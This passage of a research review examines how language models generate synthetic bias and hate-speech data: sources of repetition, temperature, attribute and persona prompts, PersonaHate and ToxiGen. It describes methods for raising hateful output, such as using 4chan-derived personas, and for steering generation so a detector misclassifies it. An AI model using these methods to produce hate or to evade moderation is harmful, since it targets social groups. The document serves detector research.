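About 95% of the first 500 generated pairs passed an internal review. Like the 92% in the Hindi study, this figure mainly reflects the removal of nonsensical or off-topic text. It doesn't show that people in Senegal, Kenya and Nigeria would recognise the stereotypes, and the team published the pairs before it had finished validating them.

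The model's training text limits both approaches. Davani and colleagues, who include several of SeeGULL's creators, warn that generation works only for groups and languages that this text covers well enough, which leaves out many marginalised communities with little presence online. Naming such a group in a prompt will still produce sentences, but they may contain stereotypes taken from better-known groups. Jha and colleagues likewise recommend using their method alongside work with the communities. They add that the choice of seeds skewed their output, and that even six annotators per pair can't know every stereotype in a region.

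## Why prompted text is narrow, and what widening it does to labels

Language models repeat themselves on harmless subjects as well as on stereotypes. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. The average cosine similarity between the embeddings of a model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Switching models added little variety, since answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82.

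These scores exaggerate the problem, because any two answers to one request share a subject and usually a style. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, had a language model sort such answers by their main idea. Pairs with different ideas still had a median similarity of 0.70, and 20% of them scored above 0.8. But they also found repetition when they counted ideas directly, as 80.5% of 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models compared time to a river. People might also favour this very old metaphor, and neither team has a human comparison. The missing comparison matters less for bias data, because a training set in which 80% of the sentences express one stereotype is poor whether people or models wrote it.

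### Causes of the repetition

A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a set of probabilities. Separate calls with the same prompt all start from the same probabilities, and the model has no record of its earlier answers. In an extreme case from the slides for *SimpleStrat*, a method for diversifying output, a model playing rock paper scissors chose rock 99 times out of 100. If a request for a biased sentence led to a joke about women drivers 30% of the time and to a particular regional stereotype 0.1% of the time, 1,000 calls would produce the joke about 300 times and would have a 37% chance of never producing the regional stereotype.

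Examples in the prompt can narrow the output further. In the English gender-bias study, GPT-3.5 copied the sentence structure of its worked examples, and SeeGULL's prompts produced fewer distinct candidates as the number of seeds rose. Some models copy more closely than others. *The Parrot Dilemma* (Møller, Dalsgaard and colleagues, 2023) asked GPT-4 and Llama-2 for nine texts similar to each example, and GPT-4's texts stayed closer to the originals, especially in wording.

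But copying can't be the whole explanation. In *Synthetic Data Generation for Training Diversified Commonsense Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2026) had a model write everyday sentences containing a few given words. Although they drew five new examples at random for every sentence, the sentences for each set of words were still very similar.

Training on human preferences is another cause. Developers start with a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and then train it to give answers that people rate highly. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that raters prefer typical text. It examines 6,874 pairs of answers from a dataset of human ratings, where both answers in each pair had the same correctness score. Raters tended to find an answer more helpful than its pair if a base model assigned it a higher probability.

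If several answers are equally good, this preference changes their probabilities as follows:

new probability ∝ (old probability)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Here α is how strongly raters prefer typical text, which the team estimated at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the base model. β sets how strongly a penalty keeps the trained model close to the base model. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which favours answers that were already common. With γ = 2, for example, theme shares of 50%, 30% and 20% would become about 66%, 24% and 11%.

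The team also followed one model, Tulu-3, through its training, measuring the diversity of its poems by mean pairwise cosine distance. Diversity was 45.4% in the base model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and 10.8% after preference training. Preference training roughly halved the remaining diversity, but about 70% of the total loss came before it. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can leave a model either too narrow or too varied, depending on the model and the data. None of these experiments asked for biased sentences, so how much each cause narrows bias data is unknown.

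### Higher temperature and word suppression

The most direct way to widen the output is to change the probabilities during sampling. Chung, Kamar and Amershi (2023), in *Increasing Diversity While Maintaining Accuracy*, tested two ways of doing this on a version of GPT-3. One was to raise the temperature, T, which changes the probability p of each token i to:

q(i) = p(i)^(1/T) / the sum of p(j)^(1/T) over all tokens j

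If three possible tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a temperature of 0.3 changes these to 91%, 9% and 0.2%, while a temperature of 1.3 changes them to 54%, 32% and 14%. The change at 1.3 is small for one token, but it applies to every token in a sentence.

The other method suppressed frequent words. After each call, a program counted the tokens generated so far and lowered the scores of the 100 most common ones. A token that made up 0.2% of the text lost 1.5 points, which divides its odds by about 4.5 at a temperature of 1. One that made up 1% or more lost 7.5 points, which divides its odds by about 1,800. This could cause trouble for bias data, because "women" and "men" would be among the most common tokens in a dataset about gender, and suppression would steer the model away from naming the groups.

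Chung and colleagues ran the experiment on eight classification tasks, including the sentiment of film reviews, clickbait headlines and the emotion in a tweet. None of the tasks was about social bias. Each prompt named a type of text and a label, such as a film review with positive sentiment. For most tasks they generated 5,600 texts per dataset, trained a small classifier on them and tested it on texts from the original dataset. They also estimated label accuracy, the share of generated texts that fit the label in the prompt.

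High temperature and suppression both raised diversity and lowered label accuracy on average, and suppression lowered accuracy more. Chung and colleagues show the size of these changes only in charts. Either method alone still made classifiers trained on the data more accurate, so the benefit of added diversity outweighed the harm from wrong labels. Using both was little better than using high temperature alone.

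Some results differ from the averages. When GPT-3 had to write a background sentence for a medical paper, it often began with "The purpose of this study was", which introduces an objective. These sentences were mislabelled as well as repetitive, so either method could improve label accuracy here. For the emotional tweets, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.3 reduced diversity in one setting because far more tweets began with "I'm so".

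Later experiments found limits to raising the temperature to diversify text. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) reports that raising it typically increases a model's coverage of real text at first, then reduces coverage below its level at a temperature of 1. In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026), a model needed a temperature of about 1.9 to match the variety of its training text, and at that setting more of its output was unlike that text.

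### Relabelling and removing out-of-scope texts

Chung and colleagues next tested whether correcting the labels would recover the accuracy lost through diversification. When GPT-3 was prompted for a tweet expressing joy but produced one expressing love, they kept the text and changed the label to love. The table gives the average change in classifier accuracy, in percentage points, compared with narrow data and its original labels.

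| Generated data | Original labels | All labels corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow (temperature 0.3, no suppression) | 0 | +6.0 |
| Wide (temperature 1.3, with suppression) | +9.4 | +23.8 |

Chung and colleagues report that widening the data added 9.4 points with the original labels and 17.8 with corrected labels, and that correcting the labels in the wide data added 14.4. These differences imply that correcting the narrow data added 6.0 points, and that widening and correcting together added 23.8. Correcting labels therefore added more than twice as many points in the wide data as in the narrow data, because a classifier learns more from a corrected label on an unusual sentence than from one on a sentence it has already seen many times.

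A classifier trained on the original human-labelled dataset corrected the labels for seven of the tasks, and GPT-3 corrected them for film reviews. Someone building a bias detector for a new language has no such classifier, and human annotators would disagree more often. The gain of 14.4 points is therefore probably the most that relabelling could achieve here.

Checking only a sample of the labels may be more realistic. The team had the labeller check 90, 180 or 270 texts per dataset, then trained simple classifiers on these to correct the rest. With 180 checked texts, about 3% of the total, classifiers trained on the corrected wide data were more accurate on average than GPT-3 was when it labelled the test texts from a few examples. Partial checking worked less well in tasks with many labels.

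The other correction was to remove texts that didn't belong in the dataset, such as a "film review" that consisted only of a title. One author read 360 texts per task and judged 0% to 21% of them out of scope, depending on the task. In the four tasks with at least five such texts, the team trained a filter on these judgements and applied it to the rest. Filtering kept label accuracy the same or raised it slightly, but often reduced diversity, and it had no consistent effect on the trained classifiers. The team suggests that the filter may have removed useful texts near the boundary between labels.

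People building bias datasets face the same choice. If a prompt asks for a biased sentence and the result is meaningful but unbiased, an annotator can discard it or label it as unbiased. A detector needs unbiased examples too, and those that mention the same groups and situations as the biased sentences are especially useful. Discarding the sentence lowers the yield in both senses, since the annotator has already spent time on it.

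### Prompts that vary stated attributes

Changing the prompt can widen the output without making the model choose unlikely words. *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator* (Yu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) compared two kinds of prompt for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The simple prompt specified only the kind of text and its topic, such as a *New York Times* article about the federal budget. The attribute prompt also specified a subtopic, length, writing style and location, chosen at random each time. For news, this gave 600 combinations per topic. GPT-3.5-Turbo suggested the attributes and their values, and the researchers chose among them.

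They generated as many texts as each original dataset contained and trained a classifier to recognise between 23 and 50 topics. Lower similarity in the table means more variety among texts on the same topic.

| Dataset | Similarity: simple prompt | Attribute prompt | Human text | Accuracy: simple prompt | Attribute prompt | Human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 75.5% | 81.3% | 83.8% |
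| Amazon reviews | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 57.3% | 66.1% | 82.2% |
| Reddit | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 53.5% | 63.3% | 84.2% |
| StackExchange | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 42.9% | 49.0% | 67.6% |

Attribute prompts improved accuracy by about 6 to 10 points. They also matched the simple prompt's results at 5% of the query cost. Raising the temperature of the simple prompt gave no significant improvement, which suggests that the prompt itself was the main obstacle.

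Part of the gain came from subjects that the simple prompt rarely produced. A classifier estimated that 68% of the simple prompt's news articles were set in North America and 0.7% in Africa. The attribute prompts' articles were spread fairly evenly over six continents. Real *New York Times* articles also lean towards North America, so an even spread may be less realistic but still useful.

Attribute prompts can also make labels ambiguous. One suggested subtopic for "economy" was the effect of trade tariffs on manufacturers, which fits "international business" equally well. Yu and colleagues had the model check each subtopic against the five most similar topics and removed the ambiguous ones. For Amazon reviews, where the model checked brands and product names instead of subtopics, this raised accuracy from 61.7% to 66.1%. Filtering the attributes before generating any text takes much less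 work than correcting thousands of labels afterwards.

In the news data, the attribute prompts lowered average similarity within each topic but raised it between topics, from 0.10 to 0.16, perhaps because articles on different topics now shared locations and styles. As a result, the news they produced was less varied overall than the simple prompt's, measured by mean pairwise distance, although the classifier did better. This is a reason to measure diversity in bias data separately for each group or label.

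Prompts for biased sentences might vary the group, the setting, the speaker's relationship to the target and how openly the sentence states the stereotype. KoSBi's prompts already varied the group. Prompts can also vary the persona.

### Asking for several answers at once

A model can also avoid repeating itself if it can see what it has already written. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang and colleagues asked for five answers in one call, each with an estimated probability. After preference training, Tulu-3's poems had a diversity of about 30% with this prompt and 10.8% when each call asked for one poem.

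The list seems to matter more than the probabilities in some tasks. When human raters scored the diversity of jokes from 1 to 4, the averages were 1.83 for separate calls, 2.93 for a plain list and 3.01 for a list with probabilities. For poems, the averages were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39, so the probabilities helped more than the list did. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that simply asking for all the answers at once worked about as well as Verbalized Sampling. However, *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* found that simple changes to prompts and sampling were not enough to restore variety in book reviews and computer code.

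Telling a model to be original is less reliable because it can make the output harder to classify. Schaeffer and colleagues tried prompts that asked for unexpected imagery or told the model to avoid the metaphor most models would choose. Among answers with a clear main idea, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35%. But the labelling model found no single main idea in 39% to 45% of the answers, up from 20%, and the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly increase. An embedding measure would have counted much of this change as added diversity.

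### A worked example with biased sentences

Suppose a team generates 1,000 sentences with a narrow prompt and another 1,000 with a wider one that varies the setting and asks for implicit as well as open bias. The figures in this example are invented. One annotator marks each sentence as biased, unbiased or doubtful, and two more annotators judge each doubtful sentence. Half of the doubtful sentences are biased. Each judgement costs $0.50.

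| | Narrow prompt | Wider prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly biased | 900 | 500 |
| Doubtful | 50 | 300 |
| Clearly unbiased or meaningless | 50 | 200 |
| Judgements | 1,100 | 1,600 |
| Usable biased sentences | 925 | 650 |
| Yield | 92.5% | 65% |
| Annotation cost | $550 | $800 |
| Cost per usable biased sentence | $0.59 | $1.23 |
| Themes covered | 20 | 60 |
| Cost per theme | $27.50 | $13.33 |

The wider prompt doubles the cost of each usable sentence because fewer sentences pass and more of them need extra judgements, but it halves the cost of each theme. Generation costs almost nothing by comparison (Yu and colleagues paid about $1 per 1,000 texts), so saving on queries hardly matters if people have to check every sentence.

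The team could save money by discarding every doubtful sentence, which would leave the wider prompt with 500 biased sentences for $500, or $1.00 each. The extra judgements add 150 biased sentences that cost $2.00 each, but these are likely to contain the implicit bias that the team widened the prompt to find. The other 150 doubtful sentences are also worth keeping as unbiased examples. If the team counts them, the wider prompt supplies 800 usable examples, again at $1.00 each.

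### Which parts of the trade-off better prompts can remove

Any increase in temperature reduces label accuracy to some extent, because it makes all unlikely tokens more likely and can't favour an uncommon stereotype over an irrelevant or meaningless phrase. A detector also needs subtle remarks in its training data to learn to recognise implicit bias, and people will disagree about how to label some of them however the researcher words the prompt.

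Repetition from sending the same prompt thousands of times can be avoided, and so can label overlap from badly chosen attributes. Yu and colleagues improved both variety and classifier accuracy by specifying attributes in the prompt. Their generated news articles still used only 21,400 different words, compared with 70,800 in the same number of real articles, so attribute prompts closed only part of the gap with human writing.

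Generating more sentences than needed and selecting among them can also help, as Zhang and colleagues found with their everyday sentences. They trained copies of one model on different datasets, then scored each copy's output for quality and diversity.

| Training data | Quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written sentences | 27.2 | 30.7 |
| Generated one at a time | 48.3 | 24.6 |
| Generated four at a time | 40.4 | 36.3 |
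| Selected from several prompting methods | 44.7 | 34.2 |

The selected sentences scored better than the human-written ones on both measures, so greater diversity doesn't always require lower quality. Among the generated datasets, however, each gain in diversity came with a loss of quality. Selection, like filtering for cultural relevance, also can't add a theme that none of the prompts produced.

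## Personas and several models as sources of variety: PersonaHate

A persona changes the imagined speaker of a text, whereas the attributes in Yu and colleagues' prompts changed what the text was about. For *PersonaHate*, Zhang and colleagues gave eight language models 2,285 personas, asked the models for views about 34 social groups, and measured how much of the output was hateful and how varied it was. Because they count only offensive discourse as hate speech, the experiment largely excludes polite stereotypes.

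### Two sources of personas

The first source was /pol/, a board on the forum 4chan with a reputation for extreme and hateful politics. From posts written between June 2016 and November 2019, the team kept those longer than 500 characters that Perspective API scored above 0.7 for identity attack. GPT-4o then described the likely writer of each post. Removing near-duplicates left 257,473 personas. The posts themselves didn't go into the training data.

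This filter excludes people who post only short insults, along with any prejudice that Perspective doesn't detect. It also admits some people who aren't clearly hateful. For example, one person whose post scored 0.73 complained that left-wing voters take political advice from film stars, and the resulting persona is a sarcastic conservative with no stated hostility to any of the 34 groups.

The other 200,000 personas came from Persona Hub, which Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024) describe in *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*. They showed a language model texts from the web and asked it who was likely to write or read each one. For example, a guideline on giving injections to children led to a paediatric nurse. They then asked it who might be close to each persona, which added people with little presence online, such as one of the nurse's patients.

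### Farthest-point sampling

Using all 457,473 personas would have taken nearly 250 million prompts. A random sample would be smaller but would consist mostly of common types, such as generic political commentators. Zhang and colleagues instead used farthest-point sampling, which starts with a random persona and repeatedly adds the one that is farthest from everything selected so far:

next persona = the i that maximises [the minimum over selected j of (1 − cos(e(i), e(j)))]

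Here e(i) is the embedding of persona i, so the term in round brackets is a cosine distance.

Suppose five personas lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 4 and 10, and the first pick is 1. The second pick is 10, which is 9 away. The third pick is 4, which is 3 away from its nearest pick. Every remaining persona is now within 1 of a pick. Choosing 0, 1 and 2 instead would have left the persona at 10 a distance of 8 from the nearest pick.

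The team ran this separately on each source and selected 1,285 personas from 4chan and 1,000 from Persona Hub. The fill distance to the full pool was 0.686, compared with 0.781 for a random selection of the same size. However, the selection reflects the range of the pool but not how common each type is, because an odd persona counts as much as one that stands for thousands of similar people.

*On minimizing the training set fill distance in machine learning regression* (Climaco and Garcke, 2023) gives a theoretical reason to keep fill distance low. For models that predict a number, it derives an upper limit on the largest expected error that rises linearly with the fill distance of the training set. This limit doesn't apply to *PersonaHate*, where the detectors predict labels and the sampling selected personas, not training texts. The evidence in *PersonaHate* is a rank correlation of 0.61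 between how far apart two personas are and how far apart their texts are.

### Generation and labelling

Each model received 155,380 prompts, one positive and one negative for every pairing of 2,285 personas with 34 groups. The groups cover race, religion, origin, gender, sexual orientation and disability. The positive prompts partly explain why only 13.9% of the 791,283 usable answers were hateful. Even if every hateful text came from a negative prompt, the yield per negative prompt would be only 17.7%.

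Four of the six automatic judges (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma-2-9B) had also written some of the texts. The other two were moderation tools from OpenAI and Meta. A text needed four votes to count as hateful, so the 87,602 texts that received two or three votes count as not hateful, although they probably include much of the implicit hate.

To check the labels, three people judged each of 400 texts. Their majority agreed with the automatic label on 87.0%. Cohen's kappa corrects this for chance:

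kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The kappa was 0.727, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 52% of the texts. Pairs of annotators had an average kappa of 0.411. The 0.727 measures agreement between two votes, and voting cancels out some individual errors, so the higher figure doesn't show that the judges are better than people.

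All three human annotators agreed on 281 texts, and the automatic label matched theirs on 276. They disagreed on the other 119, and the label matched the majority on about 72 (61%). The automatic labels are therefore reliable for clear cases but much less so for doubtful ones, where a detector most needs good labels.

For training, the team took up to 1,000 hateful texts per group and an equal number of non-hateful ones, 67,452 texts in all. Only two groups, atheists and heterosexual people, had fewer than 1,000 hateful texts. Balancing the groups left out more than two thirds of the hateful texts.

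### Hateful personas and general personas

The two sources of personas show the trade-off between yield and diversity directly.

| | 4chan personas | Persona Hub personas |
|---|---|---|
| Share of texts labelled hateful | 21.3% | 6.8% |
| Mean pairwise cosine distance | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Cost per hateful text, at $0.50 a reading | $2.35 | $7.35 |

The 4chan personas produced hateful texts about three times as often as the general personas, but their texts were less varied. The distances used to measure variety appear to cover all the texts, hateful or not. About 93% of the general personas' texts were not hateful, so their greater variety may be mostly in harmless text. Measuring distances among the hateful texts alone would have shown whether those were also more varied.

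The two hate rates, 6.8% and 21.3%, also conflict with another figure in *PersonaHate*. Both are given for texts from GPT-4o-mini, so that model's overall rate should lie between them, but Zhang and colleagues report 3.6%. The 3.6% figure fits the rest of the dataset, since with it the eight models' hateful texts add up to almost exactly the reported total of 109,788. The comparison of sources must therefore cover different texts or contain an error. It may combine all eight models, because the two rates average 14%, close to the whole dataset's 13.9%. It may also count only negative prompts. Without an explanation from Zhang and colleagues, the direction of the trade-off is more trustworthy than the exact rates.

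### Personas and direct prompts

GPT-4o-mini's texts were more varied with personas than with direct prompts (a mean pairwise distance of 0.58 against 0.42, and a fill distance of 0.67 against 0.81), but the personas may not explain the whole difference. In a separate test, the model refused 96.2% of direct requests, so the direct texts may be an unrepresentative few that it didn't refuse to write. Adding texts to a dataset can also lower its fill distance but never raise it, and Zhang and colleagues don't give the size of either set. The direct prompts asked only for negative content, so if the persona texts included positive views, the mixture of praise and abuse would itself increase the distance between texts.

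*Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting* (Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan, 2025) found a smaller effect on harmless text. Models answered 100 creative-writing prompts with no persona, a short one such as "a PR manager", or a more detailed version of it. The study measured repetition by compressing the answers. Repetitive text compresses more, so a lower compression ratio means more variety. For DeepSeek-V3, the ratio was 2.36 without a persona, 2.30 with a short one and 2.27 with a detailed one. Asking for a shorter answer without a persona gave 2.29.

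Their 100 prompts already differed from one another, so personas could add less variety than in *PersonaHate*, where thousands of prompts are about the same group. But their results suggest that a few words about the speaker may work nearly as well as the long descriptions that GPT-4o wrote.

### What each model contributed

To measure what each model added, Zhang and colleagues spread anchor points over the embeddings of all the texts and assigned each point to the model whose text was nearest. A model's marginal coverage is the share of points assigned to it.

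| Model | Usable texts | Share of prompts answered | Hate rate | Marginal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (8B) | 154,190 | 99.2% | 18.7% | 22.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 139,326 | 89.7% | 15.3% | 18.1% |
| Mistral | 122,592 | 78.9% | 15.1% | 14.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 111,018 | 71.4% | 15.2% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 109,586 | 70.5% | 3.6% | 11.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 104,218 | 67.1% | 17.5% | 9.8% |
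| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31,223 | 20.1% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 19,130 | 12.3% | 4.3% | 5.8% |

Claude wrote 2.4% of the usable texts but accounted for 5.8% of the coverage, so its texts were unusually distinct. For most other models, coverage roughly followed the number of texts, because a model with more texts is more likely to have one near any given point.

Marginal coverage also counts non-hateful text. The three commercial models supplied 20% of the usable texts but only about 5% of the hateful ones, so they mainly added variety to the non-hateful part of the dataset. Nearly all the hateful texts came from five small open models.

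Mixing models adds variety, but it doesn't ensure realism. In *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?*, Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues (2026) compared bullying conversations generated by three models with conversations role-played by teenagers. GPT-4o toned down the harmful content, and Grok-2 exaggerated the aggression. Llama-3.3-70B came closest to the teenagers' conversations but blurred the differences between the roles. A mixture of the three models' output could still misrepresent how teenagers bully each other.

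The yield may also be lower with current models. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and Kolbe (2026) tried to reproduce an earlier study of generated hate speech and found that newer models have safeguards against producing it.

### Detectors trained on the dataset

Zhang and colleagues tested their detectors on four outside benchmarks, leaving out texts labelled merely offensive. HateBenchSet consists of texts by six language models. People wrote the texts in the other three: HateXplain (posts from Twitter and Gab), Davidson (tweets) and MHS (comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit). HateXplain isn't fully independent, because the team had used it to choose the four-vote rule for its labels.

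DeBERTa-v3, with 184 million parameters, did best of the four small classifiers that had no earlier training on hate speech. Its F1 averaged 77.5% across the four benchmarks, compared with 78.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 81.1% for Llama-3.1-70B, both used with only a prompt. Its F1 was 88.9% on the generated benchmark and averaged 73.7% on the three written by people. Cardiff-RoBERTa, which was trained on 13 existing hate-speech datasets, averaged 77.1% on the same three. DeBERTa-v3 processed texts 96 times as fast as Claude.

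The team also trained existing detectors further on *PersonaHate*. The averages below for human-written text are calculated from the paper's reported scores for each benchmark.

| Detector | Generated text, before | After | Human-written text, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify-BERT | 75.4% | 86.8% | 69.6% | 71.6% |
| Detoxify-RoBERTa | 78.1% | 87.1% | 69.1% | 69.8% |
| LFTW-RoBERTa | 79.4% | 87.8% | 73.8% | 73.8% |
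| Cardiff-RoBERTa | 82.7% | 87.1% | 77.1% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.3% | 85.8% | 68.2% | 75.9% |

The average score over the full set of benchmarks rose for all four RoBERTa and BERT detectors, but most of the gain came from generated text. On human-written text, LFTW-RoBERTa didn't improve and Cardiff-RoBERTa got slightly worse. Llama-3.1-8B improved by almost eight points on both generated and human-written text. Unlike the other four, it is a general-purpose model, so it had more to learn about the task. The dataset thus seems useful for detectors with little hate-speech training, and adds much less to those already trained on human-written examples.

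### Which kinds of variety helped

To separate variety from quantity, the team trained DeBERTa-v3 on sets of equal size that covered different numbers of groups and generators.

| Training texts | Groups | Generators | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 64.5% |
| 2,000 | 1 | 8 | 70.8% |
| 2,000 | 34 | 8 | 72.6% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 1 | 72.4% |
| 10,000 | 34 | 1 | 74.7% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 8 | 76.4% |

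With dataset size held fixed, moving from one generator to eight added 6.3 points in the smaller sets and 4.0 in the larger ones. Adding groups added 1.8 and 2.3 points, respectively. Zhang and colleagues credit group coverage with a gain of 10.2 points, but they compare 2,000 texts about one group with 10,000 texts about 34, so much of the gain may come from the extra data. Their discussion also gives different averages from the results table for the same conditions, such as 67.6% instead of 64.5%. With either set of averages, both kinds of variety help and adding generators helps more than adding groups, but the sizes of the gains differ.

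Another test has the same problem with dataset size. For 12 groups that a small Qwen model performed poorly on, training on roughly 2,000 texts about the group in question raised the average F1 from 28.1% to 55.6%, while training on the full dataset raised it to 79.9%. What the model learns about one group may well help with another, but the full dataset was also more than 30 times as large.

None of these experiments varied the personas. The team didn't train one detector on persona texts and another on the same number of direct texts, or compare detectors trained on the two persona sources. The experiments therefore don't show that the wider embedding distances made the detectors better.

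### Embedding distance and coverage of real hate

Zhang and colleagues also compared the *PersonaHate* texts with HateBenchSet. The mean pairwise distance among texts about the same group was 0.580 for *PersonaHate* and 0.512 for HateBenchSet. *PersonaHate* was more varied for 31 of the 34 groups, all except atheists, Buddhists and women. They describe the texts as labelled hateful, but the comparison used about 340,000 texts from *PersonaHate*, three times as many as the judges had called hateful, so it probably included harmless answers to negative prompts.

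OPT, an older model in HateBenchSet, produced the most varied output in the comparison, with a distance of 0.758. The team says this output included incomplete sentences and stray pieces of the prompt. GPT-4's coherent texts scored 0.373. Noise can therefore raise this measure at least as much as new kinds of hate can.

In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 diversity measures and recommended against mean pairwise distance. They built sets of Wikipedia sentences that differed in the number of topics, how evenly the sentences covered them, or how far apart the topics were, then checked whether each measure ranked the sets correctly. With the embedding model that Zhang and colleagues used, mean pairwise distance was weak at detecting either more topics or more even coverage. It did better with some other embedding models. Graph Entropy, which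 first links the embeddings into a network, performed best overall. Wikipedia topics differ from themes of hate, but the result makes it risky to treat a score of 0.62 as evidence of more themes than a score of 0.51.

Fill distance comes closer to measuring coverage because it uses a reference set. However, Zhang and colleagues don't name the reference corpus behind the fall from 0.81 to 0.67, so it's unclear whether coverage of real hate speech improved. *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* (2026) calls cosine distances coarse and adds a check of how much of a taxonomy the data covers. For hate speech, such a taxonomy could list groups and the claims people make about them, and researchers could then generate examples for any empty entries.

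Covering the right groups appears to matter in practice. For *HateDay* (2024), Tonneau, Liu and colleagues labelled random tweets from eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Detectors did better where the targets in existing datasets matched the targets of real hate, with a correlation of 0.76. The amount of labelled data had no significant correlation with performance. Political groups were among the most common targets and accounted for 66% of hate in the German tweets. *PersonaHate*'s 34 groups include no political groups, castes or age groups, and more varied text about the 34 can't fill those gaps.

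Natural-sounding text also doesn't guarantee coverage, because a convincing text can repeat a familiar theme. Annotators took 59.0% of a sample from *PersonaHate* for human writing, compared with 77.5% of real posts from HateXplain. The generated texts were often convincing, but people could still tell the two sources apart better than chance.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They recommend keeping human-written benchmarks and warn against concluding that synthetic data alone fully captures real hate speech. Their dataset is in English and leaves out many cultures, people who belong to several targeted groups at once, and hate that depends on images or earlier messages.

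Adding a missing subject can take only a few hundred examples once someone has identified it. PersonaHate adapted three detectors with 540 balanced, generated examples on six topics, including ageism, vaccines and the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. On a benchmark of those topics, Llama-3.1-8B's F1 rose from 61.0% to 76.7%, and on ageism alone from 49.8% to 68.5%. These topics were several years old, so the generators had probably seen them in training. A target that emerged after their training ended could be harder to cover.

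## Generated text as a test for detectors and language models

A test score measures performance only on the kinds of bias that the test contains. Suppose a detector catches 95% of biased sentences on 20 familiar themes and 40% of those on other themes. If the familiar themes make up 30% of the biased text on a platform, the detector's recall is 95% on a test limited to those themes but 56.5% on the platform (0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 40%). Adding test sentences on the same themes would make the 95% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 56.5%.

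### ToxiGen

Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *ToxiGen*, used GPT-3 to write 274,186 sentences about 13 groups, over three times as many as in the largest of the ten earlier datasets they list. In data collected from the web, minorities appear so often in abusive posts that detectors learn to flag any mention of them. To correct this, ToxiGen includes about as many benign sentences as toxic ones for each group. The toxic sentences target groups, so they are closer to social bias than to ordinary rudeness.

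Hartvigsen and colleagues collected 20 to 50 toxic and 20 to 50 benign example sentences for every group. The toxic examples came from hate forums and Reddit, the benign ones from news and blogs, and the team added the best of GPT-3's own output to both. Each prompt listed five examples, and GPT-3 wrote another in the same style. About 98% of the resulting sentences contain no slurs or swearwords. The team calls these implicit, even when they openly call a group inferior.

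For 5% of the sentences, a program combined GPT-3's probabilities for each word with scores from a version of the detector HateBERT, favouring wording that HateBERT would misclassify. Toxic prompts then led to sentences that HateBERT scored as harmless, and benign prompts led to sentences that it scored as toxic.

In the human check, three people rated each of 792 generated sentences, and a majority thought a person had written 90.5% of them. The check included no human-written sentences, so we don't know how often the same raters would have recognised real human writing.

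### Label errors in ToxiGen

ToxiGen labels each generated sentence according to its prompt, so a sentence GPT-3 wrote from toxic examples is labeled toxic even if it isn't. Hartvigsen and colleagues had people rate another 8,960 sentences, and those ratings show how often the labels are wrong.

| Prompt | Rating that matches the label | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | Toxic | 57.9% | 66.9% |
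| Benign | Non-toxic | 90.0% | 93.2% |

If these rates hold for the whole dataset, about 57,000 of its 136,781 toxic labels are wrong. A detector that agreed perfectly with the raters would match only about 74% of ToxiGen's labels, so testing on the prompt labels penalises good detectors. The 792 sentences form a separate test set with human labels, and only 30.2% of them are harmful. Hartvigsen and colleagues report that 94.5% of toxic examples are hate speech, but that figure covers only sentences the raters had judged toxic, so it doesn't measure the accuracy of the prompt labels.

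The raters made some of the errors. For example, they rated a sentence thanking the group MGTOW as non-toxic, probably because they didn't know the group is misogynistic.

Later users have found the human-rated part noisy too. *An Empirical Study of Metrics to Measure Representational Harms* (2023) started with about 10,000 rated sentences and kept the 6,541 for which all raters agreed on the group being discussed. This removes sentences that drifted to another group, but not disagreements about toxicity.

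### What ToxiGen scores say about human-written text

Hartvigsen and colleagues fine-tuned two existing detectors on ToxiGen and tested them on three human-written datasets. They measured AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random toxic text higher than a random benign one, which is 0.50 for a detector that guesses.

| Test set | HateBERT before | After | ToxDectRoBERTa before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
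| *Social Bias Frames* (human) | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| ImplicitHateCorpus (human) | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| DynaHate (human) | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| ToxiGen's rated test set (generated) | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.93 |

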